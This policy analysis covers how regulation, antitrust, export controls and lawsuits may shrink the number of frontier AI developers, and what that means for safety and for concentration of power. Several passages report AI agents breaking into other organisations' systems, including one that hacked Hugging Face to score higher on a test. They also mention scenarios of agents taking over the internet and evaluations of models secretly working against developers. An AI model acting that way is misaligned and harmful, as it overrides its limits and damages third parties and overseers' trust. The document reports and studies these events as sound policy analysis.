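Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies exceed the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model reaches the law's compute threshold, but by Epoch AI's figures Grok 3 passed it in February 2025. New York uses the same revenue threshold, and AI Policy Daily's *Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) reported that developers above it must register by 1 January, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the California, New York and Illinois laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard, so a developer can do much of the compliance work once.

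These thresholds favour followers over leaders. Safe Superintelligence has no released model to earn revenue from, so it would presumably be exempt from the Illinois audit however large a model it trained. The leading Chinese developers probably train their models with fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case the law does not apply to them at all.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would measure size by spending as well as revenue. The July version, as Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets it out, has two higher tiers for developers of models above 10^26 operations:

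- A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit.
- A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. It must also give an independent verification organisation access to its records at any time, so that the organisation can judge whether the developer is keeping the risk of a catastrophe acceptably low.

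*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, presents the spending test as a way to spare smaller innovators. The test would still reach some start-ups earlier than the Illinois law does. Reflection, for example, would spend $1 billion in seven months at its current rent for computing. If it trained a large enough model and earned over $50 million, it would need an audit, but a $1 million audit would cost about as much as five hours of its computing.

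Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, outlined a new version on 19 November. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and catastrophic risk. The new version would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require audits and disclosures about recursive self-improvement, and that Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, had not yet agreed to the changes. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so the bill's prospects may improve in January.

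Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argues that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses most and could make some of them withdraw from a state. He gave the example of laws that require age checks conflicting with laws that restrict the personal data needed for them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Such conflicts are a problem for companies that build consumer products on other developers' models. The argument is weak for frontier developers, because the state laws on catastrophic risk are similar to one another and put their heaviest duties on large companies.

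### California's shutdown proposals

A panel that Governor Gavin Newsom appointed has proposed much stronger measures for California. They include state safety standards, independent testing from training to deployment, and the power to order an immediate shutdown or cap the use of recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). None of these measures is law yet, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, think the state could pass something similar early in 2027, because Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on it with the legislature from January.

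A shutdown would cost far more than an audit. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would allow provisional orders of up to 45 days. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $8.4 billion in 45 days. It would lose much less if the order covered one model and customers could switch to an older one. A start-up with only one model would lose all its revenue while still paying for its computing.

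CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also wants developers of large systems to show that they can shut a model down in an emergency. The developer of an open-weight model can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded. If the legislature applied the requirement to those copies, it could keep open models above the size threshold out of California, which would hurt Reflection and perhaps later Chinese models. This is a more plausible way for safety rules to reduce competition than the cost of audits, but it depends on wording that nobody has written.

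A cap on recursive self-improvement could have the opposite effect. If it slowed the developers with the best research agents most, their rivals could keep up more easily. It would also block the most direct route to a single winner, in which one developer's lead compounds.

California might also put a surcharge on audit fees to pay for CalCompute, a public computing service. If eight companies each paid $1 million for an audit, a 10% surcharge would raise $800,000 a year, enough for about four hours of the computing Reflection rents. A service of that size could help university researchers, but it wouldn't create a frontier developer.

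### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was creating a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

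Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* relays further details from The Information. The Authority would set qualifications for auditors, write guidelines for reporting incidents, define what voluntary safety commitments mean in practice and support outside organisations that test models before release. The companies are still debating whether it should test models itself. They hope to launch it by early 2027.

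They argue for the Authority partly on the grounds that nobody else is doing the job. Some members of the working group think CAISI, the US government's testing centre, lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly. The companies originally wanted federal oversight of the new body, but the White House told them to find an industry consensus first, and the plan for a partnership has stalled.

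Rivals see the proposed standards body as a way for the leading AI companies to protect themselves. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). In public, Zuckerberg has argued that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, called the leading companies' plans "a cartel by another name" in an essay quoted in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026). Both men run companies that would have to follow standards written by competitors.

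American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. Joining the AI body would be voluntary, so at first a developer could ignore it. The objection would apply if governments, insurers or large customers accepted only models that met the body's standards. The three largest labs could then write requirements that suited their own methods, such as strict control over who holds a model's parameters, and an open-weight developer might be unable to comply. The worry is reasonable, but the Authority has published no standards, so there is no evidence for it yet.

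State laws offer more mixed evidence of regulatory capture. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Companies there weakened a rule that would have applied mainly to the largest developers. Anthropic and OpenAI stayed out of the later lobbying against the Illinois law, and OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. A company that wanted to use audits against smaller rivals would have little reason to support a version that exempts most of them.

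Auditors may also become too close to the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told California's Senate that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs, CalMatters reported. Newsom's panel suggests that state officials could assign auditors instead. Auditors who are too close to the labs would make audits less useful, but they wouldn't push any developer out of the market.

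All five leading developers will probably have auditors soon anyway. In December, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, along with Nvidia, had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year.

### Mergers and licence-and-hire deals

Competition law makes an ordinary merger between two leaders difficult. American agencies presume a merger is illegal if it leaves the HHI above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points, and a merger between two of five equal-sized developers would raise it by 800. The companies could try to rebut this by arguing that one of them was about to fail and had no other serious buyer, which would be easier after a funding crash.

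A licence-and-hire deal may avoid merger review. American companies have to notify the authorities before large purchases of shares or assets. Hiring people doesn't count as buying assets, and a licence usually doesn't either if the start-up can still use and license its own technology. The authorities can still challenge such a deal, but they may hear about it only after the staff have moved.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection in March 2024 gave three authorities a chance to respond:

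| Authority | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Opened an inquiry into whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid review | No case over the deal by the end of 2025 |
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Decided in September 2024 that hiring the team and licensing its technology amounted to a merger | Cleared it, because Inflection was not a strong competitor |
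| European Commission | Took the view that the deal was a merger, but Inflection's sales were too small for an automatic review | Dropped the matter after national authorities withdrew their requests for a review |

The national authorities withdrew because the EU's highest court ruled in September 2024, in a case about the biotechnology company Illumina, that they couldn't refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The British decision matters more for a future deal between stronger companies, because it established that a licence-and-hire deal can count as a merger, and the reason for clearing this one wouldn't apply to a buyer that wanted the staff of a current leader. These deals are therefore a proven way for weak start-ups to leave the market, but it is unproven whether large developers could use them to combine.

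### Agreements to slow down

Antitrust law also limits how the leading developers can cooperate without merging. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that restrain trade, and courts normally treat an agreement simply to produce less as illegal, whatever its benefits. Yildirim reports that some legal experts think a coordinated pause in AI development could count as such an agreement. In July, Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill that would exempt some safety cooperation from antitrust law. In September, Amodei asked the government to mediate cooperation on safety, or at least make it legally possible, for instance with waivers.

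Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, doesn't expect to need a waiver. He points out that airlines share sensitive safety information and that earlier government guidance allowed companies to share information about cyberattacks. These precedents support exchanging reports of dangerous incidents much more than they support an agreement about when to train or release a model.

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thinks they want barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. But an agreement to slow down could leave room for more developers, because it would restrain spending on training. Suppose $K$ is 400 and the cost of training, $F$, is 16, so the market has room for four firms, and $K$ then triples in a year. The market would have room for only three firms if a race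 made training 3.5 times as expensive, but for five if an agreement held the increase to a doubling.

The terms of the agreement would determine whether a newcomer could take one of those places. A limit on total computing would let smaller developers catch up, while a limit on how fast each developer could grow would preserve the existing order, which is closer to what Ferguson fears.

### Export controls and a divided market

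American export controls already affect who can compete. In December 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, but none had shipped, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia said in November that it had since halted H200 shipments to China. An H200 has about the same raw speed as an H100, so Tencent's full allocation would have given it roughly 150,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.7 million for OpenAI at the end of 2025.

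Chinese developers have also rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on 16 November, and Congress is considering a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. But enforcement has been patchy. AI Policy Daily reported that the commerce secretary had not carried out a crackdown on chip diversion that Trump approved three times in 2026, and that a Chinese university that has been on a trade blacklist since 2001 had bought H200s through a local supplier.

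Tighter controls would probably keep Chinese developers behind without forcing them to close. If their computing disadvantage grew from tenfold to twentyfold, the earlier formula implies that their lag would grow from 10 months to about 13, not counting any help from copying or distillation. The controls reduce entry more than they cause exit, because they make a Chinese developer less likely to join the leading group.

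Bans on using foreign models have a narrower effect. The October 2026 order against DeepSeek applies to US federal systems, so by itself it deprives DeepSeek of one very large customer. A broader ban on Chinese models would matter much more, since the five most popular models on OpenRouter in July were all Chinese. In the other direction, OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, and the Chinese government requires public chatbots to register before they launch.

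A complete split of the world market could leave the same number of developers but give each customer fewer to choose from. In the Cournot model with $K$ at 1,600 and $F$ at 64, a single world market has room for four firms. Dividing the customers equally between two closed markets gives each market a $K$ of 800 and room for two firms. If one market has three-quarters of the customers, it has room for three firms and the other has room for only one, which would be a monopoly. The total is four in all three cases.

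This example assumes that every firm has to cover its own costs. If governments subsidised their national developers, a split could leave more developers in the world than open competition would.

Government direction of the labs is the least certain part of the national-security argument. Anthropic led Artificial Analysis' index in November 2026 despite government pressure earlier that year, and no frontier developer has yet left the market because of such pressure. A government that depends on AI for defence also has a reason to keep a second supplier.

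### Lawsuits over harm and copyright

The cost of a lawsuit depends more on what a developer is accused of than on its size, so a settlement that a large developer can easily absorb can bankrupt a small one. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit, or about $3,000 for each of about 500,000 books. The judge had ruled that training on books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to keep a library of pirated copies. At its rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $1.5 billion in about eight days. The same amount would be a third of all the money Reflection has raised.

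Under that ruling, a newcomer that buys its books legally would avoid the most expensive part of Anthropic's mistake. But other judges may decide differently, and if developers had to license all their training data, the leaders could afford the most. A licence fee is also a fixed cost, so developers with fewer customers would pay more per customer.

There is less evidence about liability for what AI systems do. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters. If he wins, the pressure would fall first on the leading developers, which have the most capable agents and the most users. Smaller developers could still find it harder to buy insurance or survive one large judgment.

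A company can also run out of money before a court decides. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued the legal-search start-up Ross Intelligence for copyright infringement in 2020. Ross closed in January 2021, blaming the cost of the case. The court didn't reject Ross's main fair-use defence until February 2025.

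## What fewer developers would mean for safety governance

If any of these pressures left only three or four frontier developers, each would have fewer rivals to worry about when it delayed a model for more testing. An agreement to slow down would need the consent of fewer companies, and inspectors would have fewer organisations to get to know. But competition between developers is one reason outsiders learn about their mistakes, and two closely matched rivals may race harder than five unevenly matched ones.

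### Agreements and inspections

If every developer makes a separate agreement with every other, $n$ developers need

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

agreements. Ten developers make 45 pairs, today's five leaders make ten, and four make six. The number of pairs matters most when developers have to check on each other directly. If they all admit the same inspector, ten developers need only ten arrangements, as many as five developers that check each other in pairs. An inspector whom everyone trusts would therefore simplify an agreement as much as losing half the developers would.

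An agreement can also collapse because one party breaks it and the others follow. If each developer has a 90% chance of keeping the agreement, whatever the others do, the chance that all of them keep it is 66% with four developers and 35% with ten.

Inspecting fewer developers would also take fewer people. METR has six employees working inside Anthropic, and at that rate ten developers would need 60 evaluators and four would need 24. Mergers would do less to reduce the work of checking data centres, because the merged company would probably keep most of them running.

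*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to make developers pause when a model turns out to have dangerous capabilities. They could pause under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or let a single auditor test all their models and pause together if any model fails. The fourth way is a law that requires both the tests and the pause. The number of developers matters less under a law, because it binds newcomers whether or not they want to take part.

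### The racing model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to study why developers might skimp on safety. Each of $n$ teams has a capability $c$, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. Each team then chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$.

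A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. At $e = 0$ the team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when $\mu$ is large, but when $\mu$ is small, a team can overtake almost anyone by taking more risks.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own choice alone. Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of a rival is worth $se$. The cost is an extra risk of $\varepsilon$ in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of $1/n$. The gain equals the cost when

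$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If this value exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because a team that will probably lose has little reason to care how safe its own AI would be.

The outcome is different if everyone knows everyone's capability. Let $\Delta$ be the leader's advantage over the team in second place. The runner-up can win only by cutting its safety to just below $s - \Delta$, so winning is worth at most $s - \Delta$ to it. Letting the leader win is worth $s(1 - e)$. The runner-up therefore stops competing once

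$$s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

and the leader can be only that careful. At $e = 1$, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 has an 80% chance of causing a disaster, and one with an advantage of 0.8 has a 20% chance.

There is also a case in which each team knows only its own capability, $x$. It then chooses $s = x/(en - e + 1)$, up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. The formulas give these chances of disaster when $\mu$ is 2:

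| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 4 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 1 | 80% | 82% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The race is safer with fewer teams in all three cases here, and knowing more about capabilities makes it more dangerous. But halving the enmity among five teams reduces the risk more than removing two of them would.

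Having more teams can also reduce the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking, only weak teams cut corners on safety. A weak team is unlikely to win against many others. With the relative importance of capability ($\mu$) at 6 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

### What the results depend on

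The real race is probably closest to the case in which all teams know each other's capabilities, because developers can test each other's released models. In that case, the number of teams affects risk only by changing the gap between the top two. The race model draws each team's capability at random, so adding teams usually narrows that gap. But when consolidation removes the weakest developer, the gap stays the same, and so does the risk. Most of the companies that have left so far had never reached the frontier, so by this reasoning their departure made the race no safer.

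At $e = 1$, two developers separated by 0.1 would have a 90% chance of disaster, compared with 40% for five developers whose leader is 0.6 ahead. In September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were two points apart on Epoch AI's index, or about seven weeks of progress. If only OpenAI and Anthropic remained at the frontier, they could still be racing just as closely.

Several other assumptions matter:

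- Precautions only slow a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *ai arms race* objected that developers may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model.
- The race has one finish and one winner. Real developers release models every few months, and a bad failure can cost them customers or bring a lawsuit while the race is still going on.
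- Only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had agents break into other organisations' systems. If any developer can cause a catastrophe, having many developers is worse than the model suggests.
- Complete safety is available to any team willing to go slowly, so a team with no rivals would face no risk at all. Amodei wrote in September that people still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside AI models. If he is right, a monopolist could cause a disaster without anyone racing it.

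These assumptions make the percentages useless as forecasts. The most useful result is that closeness and enmity can matter more than the number of developers.

### How failures spread and who notices them

Whether having fewer developers is safer also depends on the kind of failure. Suppose each developer has an independent 2% chance every year of a failure that harms everyone, such as agents escaping and taking over much of the internet. The chance of at least one such failure in a given year is 9.6% with five developers and 4% with two.

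Some failures, such as a faulty update, might harm only the developer's own customers. If customers are spread evenly, an average of 2% would be harmed each year, regardless of the number of developers. But a single failure would harm half of all customers if there are two developers, and a fifth if there are five. With two developers, the affected customers would also have only one other developer to switch to, instead of four.

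Competition can help bring failures to light. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says this led to a wave of admissions about similar incidents. Anthropic might have disclosed its own anyway, but admitting a mistake is easier when a competitor has just admitted a worse one. If there were only one developer, the public would also have no other developer's record to compare it with.

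Employees have more influence when they can choose between employers. According to an essay quoted in Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice persuaded them. He says those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. Zvi worries that some candidates name a practice just to impress Anthropic. Even if they are sincere, the method works only when several companies compete for the same people.

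Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives. If they were the only frontier developers, someone in his position would have to leave frontier research altogether. In July, more than 1,000 employees of the major AI companies signed a petition for a way to slow development, as Ghaffary and Metz reported in *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*. These employees would have less bargaining power if they had fewer employers to choose from.

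Evaluators and governments would depend more on each company too. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in a market of two it would lose access to half the frontier if its relationship with either broke down. Companies also advise governments on the rules. Anthropic drafted a federal bill that would let the Commerce Department intervene in a model's training or use if the model could cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure 50 people, according to Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. Zvi objected in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the draft would have overridden a lot of state law. Meta and Cohere can currently offer lawmakers a competing view, but with fewer developers, lawmakers would hear fewer such views from people who know the technology.

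### The pacing essays and what followed

Events since September have tested whether a few close rivals can cooperate. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), his reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research across the industry and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a group of agents could do. He estimated that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

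Amodei wanted developers in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and democracies to negotiate with authoritarian governments. The only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let independent evaluators work inside the company, with desks, badges, company computers and about the same access as its own risk staff. Anthropic could remove sensitive information from their reports, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Infobae points out that allowing outside evaluation is not the same as slowing development.

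Altman agreed with the essay and pledged the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. Musk replied, "Dario is right," but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that he didn't propose any specific policy. OpenAI's quick response is good evidence that one leader can prompt another to make a safety promise.

Keeping the promise has been harder. In October, Anthropic gave METR's six evaluators office space, company hardware and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval and publicly question any redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit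 reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

Anthropic has also named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will pay for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. But a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

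On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements giving Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access that depends on what each evaluation needs. Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the White House accord, whose terms are weaker.

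In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller research runs continue. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. But he still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

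Tech Trenches points out in *Same Song, New Ticker* that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay, because the company is the only source for both the old date and the new one. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. However, Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so Tech Trenches accepts that some delay is real.

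The industry usually gains 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points, slightly less than the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra in September. Because the lead changes so often, a six-week delay could make Anthropic miss a turn in the lead, which helps explain why neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to wait much longer alone.

A few hours after the second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities. OpenAI has also suggested measuring the pace of progress by how well models predict text, as Zvi reported in *AI #196*. Limiting that pace requires an agreed measure, but a company could stay within a limit based on text prediction while making its models more capable in other ways.

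According to Huxiu, Altman told staff in October that OpenAI couldn't let itself fall behind while it waited for everyone to coordinate. Anthropic made a similar argument after the White House accord, commenting that "you can't do safety from second place". That remark appears on a list of criticisms that Zvi discusses. If both companies believe this, each has a reason to overtake the other in the name of safety. In his second essay, though, Amodei accepted that a company can set a good example without being first.

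Developers have sometimes paused despite close competition. Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So far, the two leading developers have made short pauses on their own and given some evaluators access, but they haven't agreed on a common limit. Antitrust law is one obstacle, but even if the government removed it, they would still worry about falling behind a rival.

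### A single merged project

In *Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, tentatively concluded that merging Western developers into one project would be a bad idea, mainly because it would concentrate power. They thought the effects on racing and security were unclear. Western developers would stop racing each other, but China might speed up in response. One project would be easier to protect than several and could get more help from the government, but it would be a more valuable target for spies.

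The five leading developers together had more than 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, over three times as many as Google alone. If a merger let one project use them all, its lead over Chinese developers could grow by about five months, based on the formula for converting computing into a lag. The project could use that time for safety work, but only if its leaders didn't use it to get further ahead and China didn't respond by building more computing capacity.

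The racing model gives another reason for caution, because a merger that made the race more hostile could cancel nearly all the benefit of having fewer competitors. In the model, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 have a 45% chance of disaster when everyone's capabilities are known, while two national projects that regard each other's success as a disaster have a 42% chance.

A clause in OpenAI's charter offers a voluntary way to reduce the number of competitors, by having OpenAI assist a rival that is close to building AGI. The rival would have to share the charter's values, and the typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the racing model, such a promise could make the race safer even before anyone acted on it, because a developer that expected to join the winner would lose less by coming second, which is equivalent to lower enmity.

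But OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough and safe enough to qualify, and the charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. The lead changes hands every few weeks, so it would be hard to tell whether another project was going to finish first. Altman's October remark also makes the promise less believable, since assisting a rival would mean accepting second place permanently.

### Developers outside the agreement

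Even a complete agreement among the leaders would leave out other developers. If the leaders stopped and the best open-weight models kept improving at the usual pace, they would close their eight-point gap on Epoch AI's index in about seven months. If the leaders halved their speed, closing the gap would take about 14 months. These are probably underestimates, because followers learn from the leaders' methods and outputs, so they would slow down too.

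The 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes would shrink the leaders' advantage by 2.3 to 3.5 points. They can wait that long once and keep the lead, but a year-long pause might not be possible unless the followers slowed down as well.

Open-weight models are a particular problem because nobody can recall them. The leaders could agree to keep models with dangerous hacking abilities from the public, but this would work only until one developer released an open model with the same abilities. AISI estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months on such tasks. That could give defenders time to fix vulnerable software, but it wouldn't keep the abilities from attackers for long.

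The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a more recent model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. This ends when the follower comes to expect a catastrophe to do it more harm, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. By that reasoning, Amodei's proposals should emphasize sharing information with China about dangerous incidents more, and export controls less. But the model assumes that the follower can change its mind about the danger, and commercial open-weight developers may have a strong interest in not changing theirs.

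An agreement that included Chinese developers would also need a way to check that they were complying. Amodei compared a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the treaties that limited nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but a data centre training its next model looks the same from the outside as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access, but the Chinese state newspaper Global Times has already called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, as Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

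## What fewer developers would mean for concentration of power

Even if a smaller group of developers found it easier to agree on safety, the remaining companies would have more power over everyone else. They could charge more, or favour their own products over those of customers who compete with them. More hospitals, banks and ministries would rely on the same few models and be exposed to the same faults. The people in charge of those models might even be able to take control of a government. The number of developers affects each of these dangers differently.

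### Prices and the cost of switching

Two developers can be enough to keep prices low if their models are interchangeable, as in the Bertrand paradox. The exception is when both hold back because they fear a price war. Suppose $n$ identical developers charge the monopoly price and share a profit of $\Pi$ every quarter. A developer that undercuts the others gets all of $\Pi$ for one quarter, and the price war that follows leaves everyone with nothing. If a dollar of next quarter's profit is worth $\delta$ dollars today, keeping to the high price pays when

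$$\frac{\Pi}{n(1-\delta)} \ge \Pi, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

Ten developers would all have to value next quarter's profit at 90% or more of this quarter's. For two developers, 50% is enough.

Narayanan and Kapur consider collusion highly unlikely in AI because competition from models just behind the frontier is so fierce. For any job those models can do, the number of developers behind the frontier may matter more than the number at the frontier. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed in Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), suggested that more and more work could be within those models' abilities.

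Switching costs weaken competition even when there are plenty of rivals. Suppose rivals sell at a cost of $c$ a year, and a customer would have to spend $S$ to move and would then use the new system for $T$ years. The current supplier can charge up to

$$c + \frac{S}{T}$$

before moving is worthwhile. If the service costs $1 million a year to provide and moving costs $900,000, a customer planning three years ahead will put up with a price of $1.3 million. That is true whether there is one rival or nine. The number of developers matters more when the customer first chooses. A developer that expects to earn an extra $900,000 later can offer up to that much in discounts to win the contract, but it has no reason to do so if nobody is bidding against it.

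Switching between model families is still fairly easy. A chart in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* (Messer, 2026) shows the share of enterprises running three or more model families rising from 68% to 81%. But a company that uses three families may still find it hard to replace any one of them in the job it does.

Narayanan and Kapur worry that developers could make it harder for customers to leave, most of all by selling AI agents as "digital workers", such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, which came out in June 2026. An agent that works with every team in a company picks up knowledge that nobody has written down. The company can't replace the agent unless it can transfer that knowledge to another developer's agent. Narayanan and Kapur add that competition authorities in the United States and Britain have concentrated on the bottom layers of the industry and could miss this kind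 of lock-in.

### Customers who are also competitors

Developers increasingly sell finished products as well as access to models, which puts them in competition with their customers. *The app layer is a trap*, a post on a personal blog, gives the example of Cursor, a coding tool. Cursor paid Anthropic and OpenAI for their models while both companies marketed rival tools to its users.

Suppose a developer can run a coding task for $2 and charges companies with competing coding tools $5 for it, while programmers pay $6 for the finished product. The developer earns $4 per task through its own tool, and a competing company earns $1. Raising the $5 price to $6 would eliminate that company's margin. The developer can do this only if nobody else sells a comparable model for less, so the number of developers matters a great deal here. Even several sellers may not be enough to keep the price down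 if they all have their own coding tools to protect.

Cursor responded by building its Composer model from an open-weight model, and Cursor's own further training accounted for 85% of the total compute. Open models therefore limit the leaders' power even over companies that would prefer to buy a frontier model. Gahntz expects application developers to be at risk when they depend on a supplier in a concentrated market or when a large technology company enters their own market.

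Developers can also have power over their suppliers and staff. Vipra and Korinek warned that market leaders might press chip suppliers, computing providers and skilled staff for better terms. This is more plausible for staff than for suppliers of advanced chips, because the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the developers who buy from it.

### Many institutions relying on a few models

Relying on a few models is dangerous even if no one abuses their position. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that bugs, vulnerabilities and biases in a dominant model could spread to every sector that used it. The full *International AI Safety Report (2025)* named finance and healthcare as examples in its section on market concentration and single points of failure, and noted that there was little research on how to predict or prevent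 such failures.

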